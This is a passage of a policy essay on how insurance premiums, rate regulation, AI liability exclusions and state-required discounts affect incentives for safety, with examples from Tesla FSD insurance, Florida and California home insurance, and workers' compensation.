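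The bill was drafted this way to get around Proposition 103. A court ruled in 2005 that only the insurance commissioner can add optional rating factors, so the legislature could not create a new one itself. But the proposition never defined "driving safety record", and the bill's supporters argued that lawmakers could define it with a two-thirds vote.

The bill addressed many of the privacy objections. Insurers would have needed written consent, could not have sold the data or used it for marketing, and would have had to delete it after setting the premium, and within six months at most. They could not have required monitoring or charged drivers extra for refusing it. Rates would still have needed the commissioner's approval.

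The bill failed anyway. CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026) reported in July that the insurance department, consumer groups and privacy advocates opposed it. The department objected that it would have no control over the companies that collect the data for insurers. CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026) records that the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August, and it died when the legislative session ended.

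Senator Roger Niello thought the likely reason was cost. The department said it would need 14 more staff and $2 million to $4 million a year. Damian Kevitt, whose road-safety group sponsored the bill, told Capitol Weekly that he did not know what had happened. An insurers' lobbyist said talks with the department had been close to agreement, so a similar bill may return. Jane Kim, a candidate in the November election for insurance commissioner, had said she was sceptical.

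Opponents also doubted that drivers would save money. *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* (Darmiento, 2026) cites a study by Maryland's insurance regulator of drivers who enrolled in monitoring programmes in 2023. Premiums fell for 31.2% of them, rose for 23.6% and did not change for 45.2%. These figures are a fair objection to advertisements that promise savings, but a poor one to monitoring as a safety measure, because a programme that gave everyone a discount would not reward anyone for driving well. The unchanged premiums are more troubling, since they give drivers little reason to change how they drive.

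California's ban probably causes fewer crashes than its critics imply. If 15% of drivers accepted monitoring and had 23% fewer claims during it, as drivers did in Jin and Vasserman's study, total claims would fall by roughly 3% for six months and then return to their old level. Continuous monitoring, which cars can now do without a separate device, might reduce claims more, though nobody seems to have measured how long drivers stay careful under it.

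AB 311 might not have brought half-price FSD miles to California in any case. The bill would have allowed data about how a car operates to establish the driver's record, but a regulator could reasonably say that miles driven by software are not part of that record. The commissioner may have a simpler route, since the use of driver assistance might qualify as an optional rating factor without a new law. That factor would have to count for less than the three that Proposition 103 puts first.

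### Whether the discount tracks safety

An insurer can price FSD miles correctly only if it knows how risky they are. Lemonade began with Tesla's figures, citing 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. Tesla sells the software, so it gains if drivers and insurers believe these numbers.

Even if Tesla's figures are right, a flat 50% discount matches them poorly. Suppose claims fall in proportion to crashes and a manually driven mile costs 6 cents to insure on any road. An FSD mile should then cost about 5.2 cents on a highway and 2.2 cents elsewhere. Lemonade would charge 3 cents for both, so someone who uses FSD only for a highway commute would get a large discount for a small improvement in safety.

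Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* cites newer Tesla figures of seven times fewer major collisions and five times fewer off-highway collisions. Seven times fewer is a reduction of about 86%, yet the discount is still 50%. Lemonade may not fully believe the newer figures, or they may compare FSD with a different group of drivers. The newer figures also suggest that FSD helps more on highways than elsewhere, the reverse of the earlier ones. An insurer with its own firm estimate would not need to rely on either set.

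Drivers also choose when to turn FSD on, and many will take over when the road looks difficult, so FSD would have fewer crashes per mile even if it drove no better than a person. Crashes that happen as control passes between the driver and FSD are hard to assign to either. Campbell (2026) reported one such case in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Counting it as a manual crash would make the software look safer than it is, while counting it as an FSD crash would blame the software for something the driver did.

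Government investigators were also examining the system while Lemonade was expanding. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, upgraded one investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. Recamara reports in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* that the investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas and concerns the system's failures to detect glare and other poor visibility until just before a crash.

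A separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. When it opened in October 2025, it covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance.

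The investigations matter to an insurer because a flaw in the software, unlike ordinary bad driving, affects every car that runs it. Claims could therefore rise for many customers at once after a bad update. The investigations do not show that FSD miles are more dangerous than manual ones. Fifty-eight reports from millions of cars are weak evidence about risk per mile, and a system could run the occasional red light and still crash less often than people do.

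Lemonade should be able to find out whether its price is right much sooner than the insurer of a clinic's triage software. Suppose manual driving produces six claims per million miles. Over ten million FSD miles, an insurer would expect about 52 claims if the true reduction were 14% and 30 if it were 50%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Around 830 customers driving 1,000 FSD miles a month would cover that distance in a year. The clinic's insurer, in the running example, needed records from 2,700 firms and had to know which of them took the precaution. Lemonade already knows which miles were driven with FSD, although Tesla will update the software several times during that year.

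The insurer pays the claims, so it has an incentive to judge the risk correctly. Its discount is therefore a better signal of safety than Tesla's statements alone. If the insurer still charges half price after a few years of its own claims data, outsiders can trust the discount more.

### Paying for use or paying for care

Even if Tesla's figures were exact, the discount would not fully track safety. Lemonade's price depends on whether FSD is on, but FSD's safety depends partly on whether the driver is watching. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president, accepts this. Recamara reports his view that the 50% measures how much safer a driver is when using the technology, not how safe the technology is when driving alone.

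Suppose a manual mile costs 6 cents in claims, an FSD mile with an attentive driver costs 2 cents, and an FSD mile with a distracted driver costs 5 cents. If two-thirds of FSD miles have an attentive driver, the average is 3 cents, and the half-price rate is correct. But attentive and distracted drivers both pay 3 cents, so paying attention doesn't lower a driver's price. If drivers come to trust the software and only half of FSD miles have an attentive driver, the average rises to 3.5 cents. Lemonade would then have to raise the FSD rate for everyone.

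Tesla's score has the same gap. Tesla gives every FSD mile a score of 100 and averages it with the score for the driver's manual miles. A poor driver who scores 70 on manual miles but uses FSD for 80% of the distance gets 94. A careful driver who scores 93 and never uses FSD keeps that 93 and may pay slightly more.

Both insurers do reward careful manual driving, Lemonade through separate discounts and Tesla through the rest of the score. FSD also gives drivers a small financial reason to watch the road, because it switches off if it detects that they aren't paying attention, and the remaining miles are then charged at full price. Losing the discount for a ten-mile trip at these rates would cost 30 cents. Drivers have a much stronger reason to pay attention, which is that they could be hurt in a crash. The manager of a clinic or a law firm doesn't face that risk when an AI system makes a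 mistake, so a business that got half-price cover for every case its system handled would have less to stop it from automating cases and leaving them unchecked.

An insurer could close the gap by basing its price directly on how well the driver supervises the car. The car already checks whether the driver is attentive, so it could report how often it had to intervene, and the insurer could charge 2 cents or 5 cents a mile depending on that count. California's present rule would forbid this. AB 311 might also have made it difficult, because the bill would have barred insurers from collecting video of people inside the car or anything close to biometric data. It might have allowed a count of how often the system switched itself off, which is probably the closest thing to a safety record for a driver who lets software steer.

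## What happens when insurers leave a market or exclude a risk

A premium can reward care only if an insurer will sell the policy. An insurer that cannot charge enough, or does not know how much to charge, may stop selling in a state or stop covering a particular risk. Home insurers have pulled back from parts of Florida and California, and business insurers have begun asking regulators to let them exclude AI losses.

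### How a market unravels

Workers' compensation in the 1980s shows how rate suppression can drive insurers away. According to Harrington and Danzon, regulators refused the increases that insurers said they needed, so insurers declined more employers, who moved to the residual market. The remaining insurers had to cover that market's deficit, so they needed to charge their ordinary customers more. If regulators refused that increase too, insurers lost money on ordinary policies as well and declined still more employers.

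Suppose every employer costs $1,000 a year to insure, the residual market charges $800, and ordinary insurers cover the difference by charging their own customers more.

| Residual market's share of employers | Extra charge per ordinary customer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $22 |
| 30% | $86 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 65% | $371 |

The extra charge grows faster than the residual market because fewer ordinary customers are left to pay a larger deficit. If the regulator lets ordinary premiums rise by no more than $80, insurers lose money on every policy once the residual market covers about 29% of employers. The residual market's share of premiums passed 50% in several states during the 1980s. The markets in Maine and later Rhode Island virtually collapsed because too few ordinary customers remained to pay the deficit.

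Insurers are slow to leave a state, but they can sell less without leaving. An insurer's share of the deficit depends on its share of ordinary business, so it can pay less by turning customers away, which makes its competitors pay more. Semafor's *Why climate change is driving up home insurance premiums* describes the same problem in home insurance.

A cheap residual market can also penalise employers for becoming safer. In this example, when the residual market insures 30% of employers, an employer that became safe enough for an ordinary insurer to accept would pay $1,086 instead of $800, unless the new insurer gave it a large discount.

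From about 1990, many states passed laws to reduce claims and changed how they regulated rates. By the end of 1998, the residual market's national share had fallen to about its level in the early 1980s. The two kinds of reform came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Florida and California

Florida's last-resort home insurer, Citizens, shows how quickly a residual market can grow and shrink. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Citizens' CEO Cerio to Step Down in January*, reports that ten private insurers failed and premiums rose sharply. Homeowners moved to Citizens, where state law limits premium increases, and by September 2023 it had more than 1.4 million policies, the most of any property insurer in the state. By the end of October 2026 it had 216,447. Sczesny (2026), in *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer’s policy count falls*, gives the latest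 count as 196,000, about 86% below the peak.

Rabb links the fall to laws passed in 2022 and 2023 that curbed lawsuits over claims. Florida did not have to remove the limit on Citizens' premium increases first, which suggests that the cost of claims was a large part of the problem.

When established insurers leave a market, others may replace them. Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva's *When Insurers Exit* (2024) found that as established insurers cancelled policies in Florida's riskier areas, new insurers with too little capital moved in, and nearly 20% of them became insolvent. An insurer with too little capital, like a judgment-proof firm, has less reason to worry about very large losses, so it may charge too little to insure risky homes.

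When an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims and bills the surviving insurers. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that these bills lead financially strong insurers to sell less in states where others have failed. Surviving insurers also pay for the residual market's losses, which may give them a second reason to cut back.

California's residual market for property insurance, the FAIR Plan, grew from about 240,000 policies in September 2021 to 645,987 four years later, according to its *Key Statistics & Data*. The plan attributes this growth to worsening wildfires and inadequate rates. It had 668,609 policies in December 2025, according to a California State Assembly paper. It added 15,779 in the first quarter of 2026 (Intelligent Insurer, *California FAIR Plan exposure growth slows Q1, now up 25% YoY*, 2026) and 12,305 in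 the second (California Department of Insurance, *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%*, 2026), bringing the total to nearly 700,000.

After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's FAIR Plan faced more than $4 billion in claims. It collected $1 billion from the state's insurers, which could pass much of the cost on to their own customers. The Stanford Climate and Energy Policy Program's *Interactive Maps* (2025) notes a concern that insurers will sell fewer policies to avoid such bills.

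In December 2024, California completed rule changes that let insurers use computer models of future catastrophes to set rates and include the cost of reinsurance. In return, insurers must commit to selling more policies in areas with high wildfire risk. Eleven groups of home insurers had made commitments by August 2026. Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026) reports that the FAIR Plan had 4,951 fewer residential policies at the end of October than at the start, the first monthly fall on record.

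The insurance department partly credits the new rules. But the FAIR Plan's rates rose by an average of 29.1% that month (CBS News, *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%*, 2026), so some customers may have left because the plan had become more expensive. One month's figures are not enough to separate the two explanations. Jane Kim, the incoming insurance commissioner, plans to review the new rules.

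### Rising danger or regulated prices

Home insurance would have become more expensive even without rate regulation. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) used homeowners' mortgage payments to estimate more than 74 million premiums from 2014 to 2024. The effect of disaster risk on premiums doubled over that period, partly because investors around the world began charging more to bear catastrophe risk.

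To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers need to compare places with similar danger but different rules. In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) first used filings from 2009 to 2019 to rank states by how close insurers' approved rates came to the rates the insurers had calculated they needed. They then compared neighbouring ZIP codes on either side of a border between a strict state and a lenient one, where homes face nearly the same weather. After a local disaster, the same insurer raised its rates more on the lenient side.

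Insurers could make a state look strict by requesting higher rates than they need. Oh and colleagues found little sign of this, and insurers earned lower profits in the states the researchers classed as strict. The researchers estimate that rates in those states would have grown 13 percentage points more over the long run if the states had been regulated like the others.

Oh and colleagues also found that insurers raised rates in lenient states after losses in strict ones. By their account, a disaster in California would raise premiums in Virginia and New Hampshire but barely change them in California. State regulators reject this. In a draft NAIC paper, *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a task force argues that insurers must justify each state's rates with that state's data, and that competitors would undercut an insurer that charged too much. It attributes the apparent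 subsidies between states to other causes, such as the timing of rate filings and the rising cost of rebuilding.

Much of this reply describes what the rules are meant to prevent. A national rise in building costs would not explain why rates in lenient states responded to losses in strict states but not to losses in other lenient ones. The dispute is about who pays for the strict states' disasters, but the more important finding for safety is that premiums in strict states follow risk less closely. This weakens a homeowner's reason to fit a fire-resistant roof, though Oh and colleagues did not measure whether homeowners responded.

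The 2022 version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* reported that large insurers had rarely left states that strictly regulate rates. The Journal of Finance version reports that the gap between rates and risk has increased exits from those states. So prices may fall behind risk for years before many insurers leave.

Car insurance is a useful check on whether price controls drive insurers away, because hurricanes and wildfires cause few car claims. Grace describes three states where car insurers left or stayed away under strict price controls and returned when the controls were relaxed. In South Carolina, the number of insurers more than doubled after a 1999 reform. New Jersey changed its rules in 2003, and by 2009 the newcomers had almost 29% of the market. Nine insurers entered Massachusetts after it began to allow more competition. Grace wrote for insurers, who probably preferred examples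 that support their case, but these three suggest that price controls can drive insurers away even when the underlying risk is fairly stable.

The evidence from California's low-risk areas is weaker. United Policyholders' *California’s FAIR Plan carries growing load as insurers retreat beyond wildfire zones* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found that mostly urban areas with less fire risk account for 14% of the FAIR Plan's policies and 28% of the value it insures. Wildfire risk alone does not explain why owners there cannot find ordinary cover. But those properties are worth about twice the plan's average, so insurers may be avoiding some of them because a single loss would be large.

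### Buyers who leave

Buyers leave too, and the safest often have the strongest reason to. In the workers' compensation example, when the residual market covers 30% of employers, an employer that can pay its own claims saves the extra $86 by insuring itself. The deficit then falls on fewer customers, so the next employer has a slightly stronger reason to leave.

In Texas, an employer can leave the workers' compensation system without proving that it could pay its workers' claims. About 20% of workers there had no workers' compensation cover in 2014, compared with 1.4% in other states. Cabral and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in premiums reduces cover by 3%. They based this estimate on changes in the state's table of relative premiums for different kinds of work. These changes averaged about 9% up or down and did not reflect any one employer's safety.

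At that rate, a 20% surcharge to pay for a residual market would lead about 6% of buyers to drop coverage. That is too few to cause a collapse by itself, but which buyers leave matters more than how many. In Texas, the employers who dropped out did not seem to be the safer ones, but careful AI deployers might leave because they know more about their own risk than their insurers do.

### What the AI exclusions remove

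An insurer can avoid AI losses by adding an AI exclusion to a policy at renewal, without having to leave the state or lose the customer. This costs much less than abandoning a market, so insurers could withdraw from AI coverage far faster than they withdrew from workers' compensation.

CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The news outlet The Information reported on 23 April that more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers had been approved. Approval only permits an insurer to use the wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), says nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until renewals come in.

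Many insurers base their general liability policies on standard wordings from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler lists three:

| Wording | What it removes when generative AI is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas |
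| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work | A chair designed with AI collapses |

The three wordings apply to general liability and product cover. Insurers would need other exclusions to remove AI losses from a clinic's malpractice policy or a law firm's professional liability policy.

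The exclusions could still remove a lot of coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI and defines generative AI broadly, as a trained system that can create content or responses. An insurer might use the phrase to refuse a claim in which AI played a small part, such as when a technician follows a manual that a chatbot helped write.

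The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. The system may not count as generative AI because it sorts products and does not write or draw anything, but an insurer could argue that each pass or fail is a "response". Until courts decide such cases, a deployer may not know whether it is insured.

### Why insurers exclude AI instead of charging more

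Price controls seem to have played little part so far. Most states let insurers change general liability rates without prior approval, so most insurers worried about AI could have filed higher rates. CSIS blames insurers' inability to see how customers use AI. It cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright because insurers cannot put a limit on the largest possible loss, estimate how often losses will occur, or learn enough about the buyer. Lyons adds that one faulty system could produce thousands of claims at once.

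Insurers that are mostly free of rate approval have been cautious too. Specialist AI policies, which are probably sold mainly as surplus lines, have limits of no more than $25 million to $50 million. If regulated prices were the main obstacle, these insurers should be willing to offer much more coverage at a high enough price. To bring insurers back, CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, a working group on exclusions, independent checks on AI systems, and a federal backstop, but not freeing insurers' rates.

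Price controls could still matter in a few states. An exclusion works like a price rise if the customer pays the same premium for less cover. In California, an insurer needs approval to charge more, and it may find it easier to win approval for an exclusion. It may also exclude AI because it worries that officials will refuse an increase later if AI losses jump. There is little evidence for either explanation yet, but renewal records could be used to test both. If insurers add the standard exclusions to similar firms' policies much more often in California than in states with little control over rates, regulation is probably part of the reason.

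### What an exclusion does to care

An exclusion can make a firm more careful if its premium previously did not reflect its AI risk. In the running example, the precaution costs $24,000 a year and reduces the chance of a $1 million claim from 10% to 7%.

| The deployer's position | What the precaution saves it each year | Who pays a $1 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a policy whose price ignores AI | nothing | The insurer |
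| AI excluded, and the firm can pay the claim | $30,000 | The firm |
| AI excluded, and the firm has only $500,000 | $15,000 | The firm pays half, and the victims lose the rest |
| Separate AI policy priced by risk | $37,500 | The insurer |

If the risk is excluded, a firm that can pay its own losses gains $6,000 a year, after costs, from taking the precaution. For such a firm, exclusion works better than cover whose price doesn't depend on its conduct, which gives it no financial reason to take the precaution. A firm with only $500,000 in assets might take some cheaper precautions, but its victims could no longer recover everything they are owed. For a firm with $50,000 in assets, the precaution would be worth only $1,500 a year.

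Cabral and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Butler of Texas employers, which found no consistent difference in workplace deaths between those that bought workers' compensation insurance and those that did not. Firms without it reported fewer sprains and strains, perhaps because they were a little safer or because their workers had less reason to report minor injuries. Injured workers can sue an employer without this insurance, much as a customer can sue a deployer that has lost its AI cover. The Texas evidence suggests that losing cover may change safety less than the example implies, though firms that choose to go without insurance probably differ from those whose insurer has withdrawn it.

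An exclusion can also make a firm stop using AI, because many customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. That makes customers safer if the AI made more mistakes than the staff it replaced. If it made fewer, the exclusion pushes the firm back to using staff, which is more dangerous, because its ordinary policy still covers human mistakes.

Lyons thinks AI may follow the path of cyber insurance. About twenty years ago, insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies without ever having priced the risk. They excluded it, and a large market for separate cyber policies developed. An exclusion may be a step towards premiums that reflect how a firm uses AI, since it forces the customer and the insurer to discuss the risk. However, CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

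### A last-resort insurer or a federal backstop for AI

If many deployers could not find cover, a state might create a residual market, or pool, to insure them. The pool's effect on care would depend heavily on its price. If it charged every deployer in the running example $80,000, careful and careless firms would pay the same, so the price would not reward safer use. Private insurers could not win careful firms, because they would need to charge them $87,500. The pool would also lose money on an average mix of customers.

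If the pool charged $125,000, the full price for a careless firm, a careful firm could save $37,500 by proving its care to a private insurer. The pool would not need to judge anyone's safety, because careful firms would be rewarded for leaving it. For this to work, a private insurer must be able to recognise careful firms, and officials must keep the pool's price high, which might be difficult. Florida law limits Citizens' premium increases, and a pool for clinics and small shops would probably face demands for similar limits.

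A federal backstop would address a different problem, many claims arriving at once. CSIS proposes one modelled partly on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and then share the cost of a larger accident. It wants Congress to prepare the scheme but introduce it in stages. One deployer's claim would not draw on public money, but if a widely used model failed everywhere on the same day, 500 claims of $1 million would use up the $500 million layer of private cover in the AIUC report's sketch.

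Whether a government backstop weakens the reward for care depends on which losses it covers. Suppose $40,000 of the careless firm's $100,000 expected loss comes from a general failure of the model that no check by the firm's staff could prevent. The precaution cuts the other $60,000 to $30,000. If the government covered the general failure for free, premiums would fall from $125,000 to $75,000 for the careless firm and from $87,500 to $37,500 for the careful one. The difference would still be $37,500, so the firm would have as much reason as before to check its system's decisions.

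A free government backstop for widespread AI failures would remove one reason for a firm to avoid depending on the same model as everyone else. Without the backstop, an insurer that understood this danger could charge less to a clinic that used a less common system or was able to switch to manual triage within an hour. With the backstop, the insurer would not pay for a widespread failure and would have no reason to offer that discount. The government could keep the incentive by charging insurers for the backstop according to how many of their customers rely on the same model, but it would then have to price the risk that insurers say they cannot estimate.

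Home insurance may need a backstop for a different reason. Insurance Business' *Academics propose a Federal backstop for the homeowners' insurance crisis* describes a plan for a federal reinsurer called US Re, which is meant to address reinsurance costs that its proponents call high and volatile. Home insurers already have long records of fires and storms, so cheaper reinsurance could bring some of them back even if they learned nothing new about those risks. Cheaper reinsurance would also help AI insurers with the largest losses, but they still couldn't tell a careful clinic from a careless one.

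## Ways to reward safety when prices are constrained

A state that limits premiums can still try to use them to reward care. It can order insurers to give discounts for certain precautions, let underwriters vary prices within a set range, or pay its subsidy in a form that preserves the price difference between careful and careless buyers. Insurers can also favour careful customers without changing the price, for example by refusing to cover a firm that lacks a safeguard. All of these methods depend on reliable measurement of the precautions, and politicians can weaken most of them.

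### Discounts that states require

The best evidence on compulsory discounts comes from home insurance. In October 2022 California became the first state to require discounts for protecting a house against wildfire. Insurers that use wildfire risk to set prices must give discounts for ten measures, such as a fire-resistant roof or clear ground around the house, and for living in a community with a recognised fire-prevention programme. Each insurer decides how large the discounts are.

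*From Risk to Reward* (Ludington, Liao and Walls, 2025) collected the discounts that California's largest insurers had filed. An owner who took every protective measure, in a community that qualified, would save an average of about $216 a year with insurers that discount the whole premium. Most insurers discount only the wildfire part of the premium, and their average saving was about $102. Fully protecting an older house costs roughly $40,000, or a little under $2,300 a year over 25 years. A single measure can earn almost nothing. E&E News' *California insurers begin giving discounts for fire-proofed homes* gives the example of a State Farm customer who would save $14 on a $13,800 premium by installing fire-resistant windows.

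The discounts are probably too small for the amount of risk the measures remove. Ludington and colleagues cite research by Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower, who found that houses built under California's wildfire code were 34% less likely to burn down than similar older ones. Insurers that discount the wildfire part of the premium take an average of less than 8% off it for all ten household measures together. That is a large gap, although the code and the ten measures are not identical and one insurer offers 37%.

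One reason is that California treats the discounts as costing insurers nothing. An insurer that takes $100 off the premium of a house that already had a good roof loses $100 and prevents no claims. It can recover the money by raising its general rates only if it shows which customers will get which discounts, and Ludington and colleagues found four cases in which the state had allowed this. Insurers therefore have a reason to keep the discounts small. Three insurers stopped using wildfire risk in their prices, so they owe no discount on more than 500,000 policies.

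Sproul (2025), in *Safer from Wildfires*, argues that the rule creates perverse incentives and adverse selection, and would instead require insurers to sell in high-risk areas and owners there to buy. That would stop safer owners from dropping out, but it would not make the discounts larger. A rule requiring insurers to reward human checks on AI would be easier to escape than the wildfire rule, because insurers could exclude AI losses altogether.

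Florida's discounts were large, but most of the money went to owners who had changed nothing. RMS's *Study of Florida's Windstorm Mitigation Credits* (2010), which the state commissioned from the catastrophe-modeling company, explains why. The state measured each discount against the weakest type of house, which made up 1% of homes, so the other 99% qualified for a discount. Insurers then subtracted these discounts from rates they had calculated for an average house.

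In the running example, the average premium is $106,250, and the careful firm should pay 30% less than the careless one. If the insurer takes that 30% off the average, the careful firm pays $74,375, the careless firm still pays $106,250, and the insurer's income falls by 15% although claims are unchanged. The insurer can fix this by raising the starting rate to the careless firm's full price of $125,000. The 30% discount then gives the careful firm its proper price of $87,500.

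In 2007 Florida at first refused to let insurers raise their starting rates in this way. It later allowed increases in principle, but asked for evidence that an insurer could gather only by inspecting nearly every house it covered. RMS estimated that average premiums fell by 20% once about 20% of owners had arranged inspections, while only 2% of owners had strengthened their homes. Using a model of costs and savings rather than observations of what owners did, RMS calculated that 10% to 20% would eventually strengthen their homes if starting rates could rise.

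The inspections were also unreliable. The owner books the inspector and pays the fee, according to slides in the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2025). When Citizens, the state's last-resort insurer, reinspected 1,500 homes, it found error rates of 40% or more for roof coverings, roof fastenings and window protection, according to Radey's *Citizens Provides Reinspection Results* (2010). Colodny Fass' *Citizens Property Insurance Corporation to re-examine wind mitigation policies* describes a larger round of about 180,000 inspections, after which premiums rose for nearly 71% of homes and fell for 7.5%. Correcting honest mistakes should have raised and lowered premiums more evenly. Citizens may have started with the homes it doubted most, in which case inspections across the state were more accurate than the ones it rechecked.

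*Uneven Adaptation* (Ge, Kalda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether bigger discounts change how much owners do to protect their homes, using more than 18 million Citizens policy records from 2002 to 2023. Florida's discounts are a percentage of the premium, up to 47%, so the same discount is worth more dollars when the premium is higher. The study compares owners in the same ZIP code whose premiums rose by different amounts because their policies renewed in different months. On average, a larger dollar discount had no detectable effect. Owners in expensive areas did more to protect their homes, while owners in cheaper areas did less, probably because the higher premium used up money they needed for the work.

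Alabama has come closest to making the discount match the loss. Its law gives houses certified under FORTIFIED, a standard written by a research institute that insurers support, a discount of 20% to 60% on the wind part of the premium. Ludington and colleagues cite an estimate that the average owner saves $366 to $915 a year. Bringing a $400,000 house up to the standard costs about $8,000, or $459 a year, so the discount often covers the annual cost.

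The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025) reports that certified homes had 55% to 74% fewer claims than conventional ones after the September 2020 storm. The study left out damage from falling trees, which the standard does not prevent, and ASIS International notes that 46% of Sally claims involved trees or other debris. If certification prevented none of those, it would have cut all claims by roughly 30% to 40%, which is within the range of discounts the law requires. The cheapest certificate, which covers only the roof, may justify a discount above the bottom of that range, since it cut claims by 73%, according to Gottlieb's *FORTIFIED Roofing Pays*.

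Certified homes also did better than homes built to the same specifications without the certificate. The study did not investigate why. Builders may work more carefully when they know an evaluator is coming, or careful owners may be more likely to ask for a certificate.

Owners in Alabama did respond. FORTIFIED certificates rose from 18,864 in 2020 to 52,805 in 2024, most of them in Alabama (Powell 2025, *Resilience in Alabama*). The state also offers grants, but 83% of its certified homes came through the private market. The discounts, the grants and the memory of Hurricane Sally all encouraged owners at once, so nobody can say how much the discounts achieved alone.

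Alabama could write a percentage into law because engineers had studied wind damage for years. No one has comparable evidence on how much a human check reduces an AI deployer's claims, and a legislature that picked a number now might have trouble changing it later. Florida addresses that problem by requiring its regulator to review its discounts every five years, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation.

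### Credits within an approved range

Schedule rating gives insurers more freedom than a required discount does, because they can set credits and surcharges within an approved range. An insurer could file a plan with credits for firms that have a person review risky decisions before they take effect, test each software update before using it, and can switch the AI system off quickly.

In the running example, the average premium is $106,250. A credit of about 17.6% for the careful firm and an equal surcharge for the careless one would produce the free-market prices of $87,500 and $125,000. If the state limited credits and surcharges to 10%, the safety signal would be only $21,250, so a precaution that costs $24,000 would not be worth buying. The precaution breaks even at a limit of about 11.3%. A limit of 25% would be more than enough for the AI controls alone, but it would also have to cover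 everything else the underwriter considers, such as staff training and the state of the building.

Surcharges matter as much as credits. If the state allowed only credits, the careful firm would save $18,750, half the free-market signal, and the insurer would lose income as Florida's insurers did.

If the state also held the average premium down by 20%, to $85,000, the insurer would have to widen its adjustments to about 22% to keep the full signal of $37,500. It probably would not, because an insurer that loses money on its average customer has little reason to offer discounts. Workers' compensation insurers in the same position cut their schedule credits in the 1980s.

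Underwriters can also misuse their discretion. They can give a credit on weak evidence to win a customer, or withdraw one from a firm that has changed nothing because the insurer needs money. Fixed criteria would make this harder, but firms could satisfy them without taking more care. If the plan rewarded clinics for the share of high-risk decisions that a nurse opened, nurses could open the records without reading them. An insurer would do better to plant a few wrong decisions in the queue and count how many the nurses corrected.

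Small deployers might not qualify for schedule rating. When some states began to allow it for workers' compensation in the 1970s and 1980s, they left out small employers, according to Harrington and Danzon. Large deployers need schedule rating less, since many of them can already avoid rate approval by buying surplus lines cover.

### Aid paid outside the premium

A state that wants to make insurance affordable can pay buyers directly and leave premiums alone. The table compares three ways to spend an average of $21,250 per firm in the running example, where half the firms take the precaution.

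| How the state helps | Cost to a firm without the precaution | Cost to a firm with it | Safety signal | After paying $24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $125,000 | $87,500 | $37,500 | +$13,500 |
| 20% off every premium | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | +$6,000 |
| State pays everything above $85,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 | none | −$24,000 |
| Fixed payment of $21,250 | $103,750 | $66,250 | $37,500 | +$13,500 |

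Only the fixed payment keeps the whole reward for taking the precaution. The cap on what firms pay removes that reward, and it costs the state more once careful firms drop the precaution. Every firm's premium is then $125,000, and the average subsidy rises to $40,000.

The payment has to stay fixed when the premium changes. If officials reset each firm's payment every year to 20% of its previous premium, a firm that became safer would lose part of its aid a year later, and the scheme would work like a delayed percentage discount. Like anything that makes insurance cheaper, a fixed payment also encourages some uses of AI that are not worth the risk.

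Politicians may prefer the worse methods, which hide the subsidy in other buyers' premiums, because a fixed payment would appear in the state budget every year.

A state can also subsidise the precaution itself to offset the effect of regulation that compresses premiums. In the opening example, compression cut the safety signal to $17,500 at worst, so a grant of $6,500 a year towards the $24,000 precaution would make it worthwhile again.

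Louisiana uses this approach for houses, paying owners up to $10,000 towards a FORTIFIED roof. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Louisiana Fortify Homes Program* (2025) surveyed applicants. The median roof cost $16,229 and cut the owner's yearly premium by $1,250, or 22%. At that rate, an owner would recover their cost in 13 years without the grant and five years with it. Most owners said the grant had been decisive, but only 21% of the people contacted replied, and grateful recipients may have been more likely to answer. Nearly two-thirds of the FORTIFIED certificates that Louisiana owners gained after January 2023 involved no state grant.

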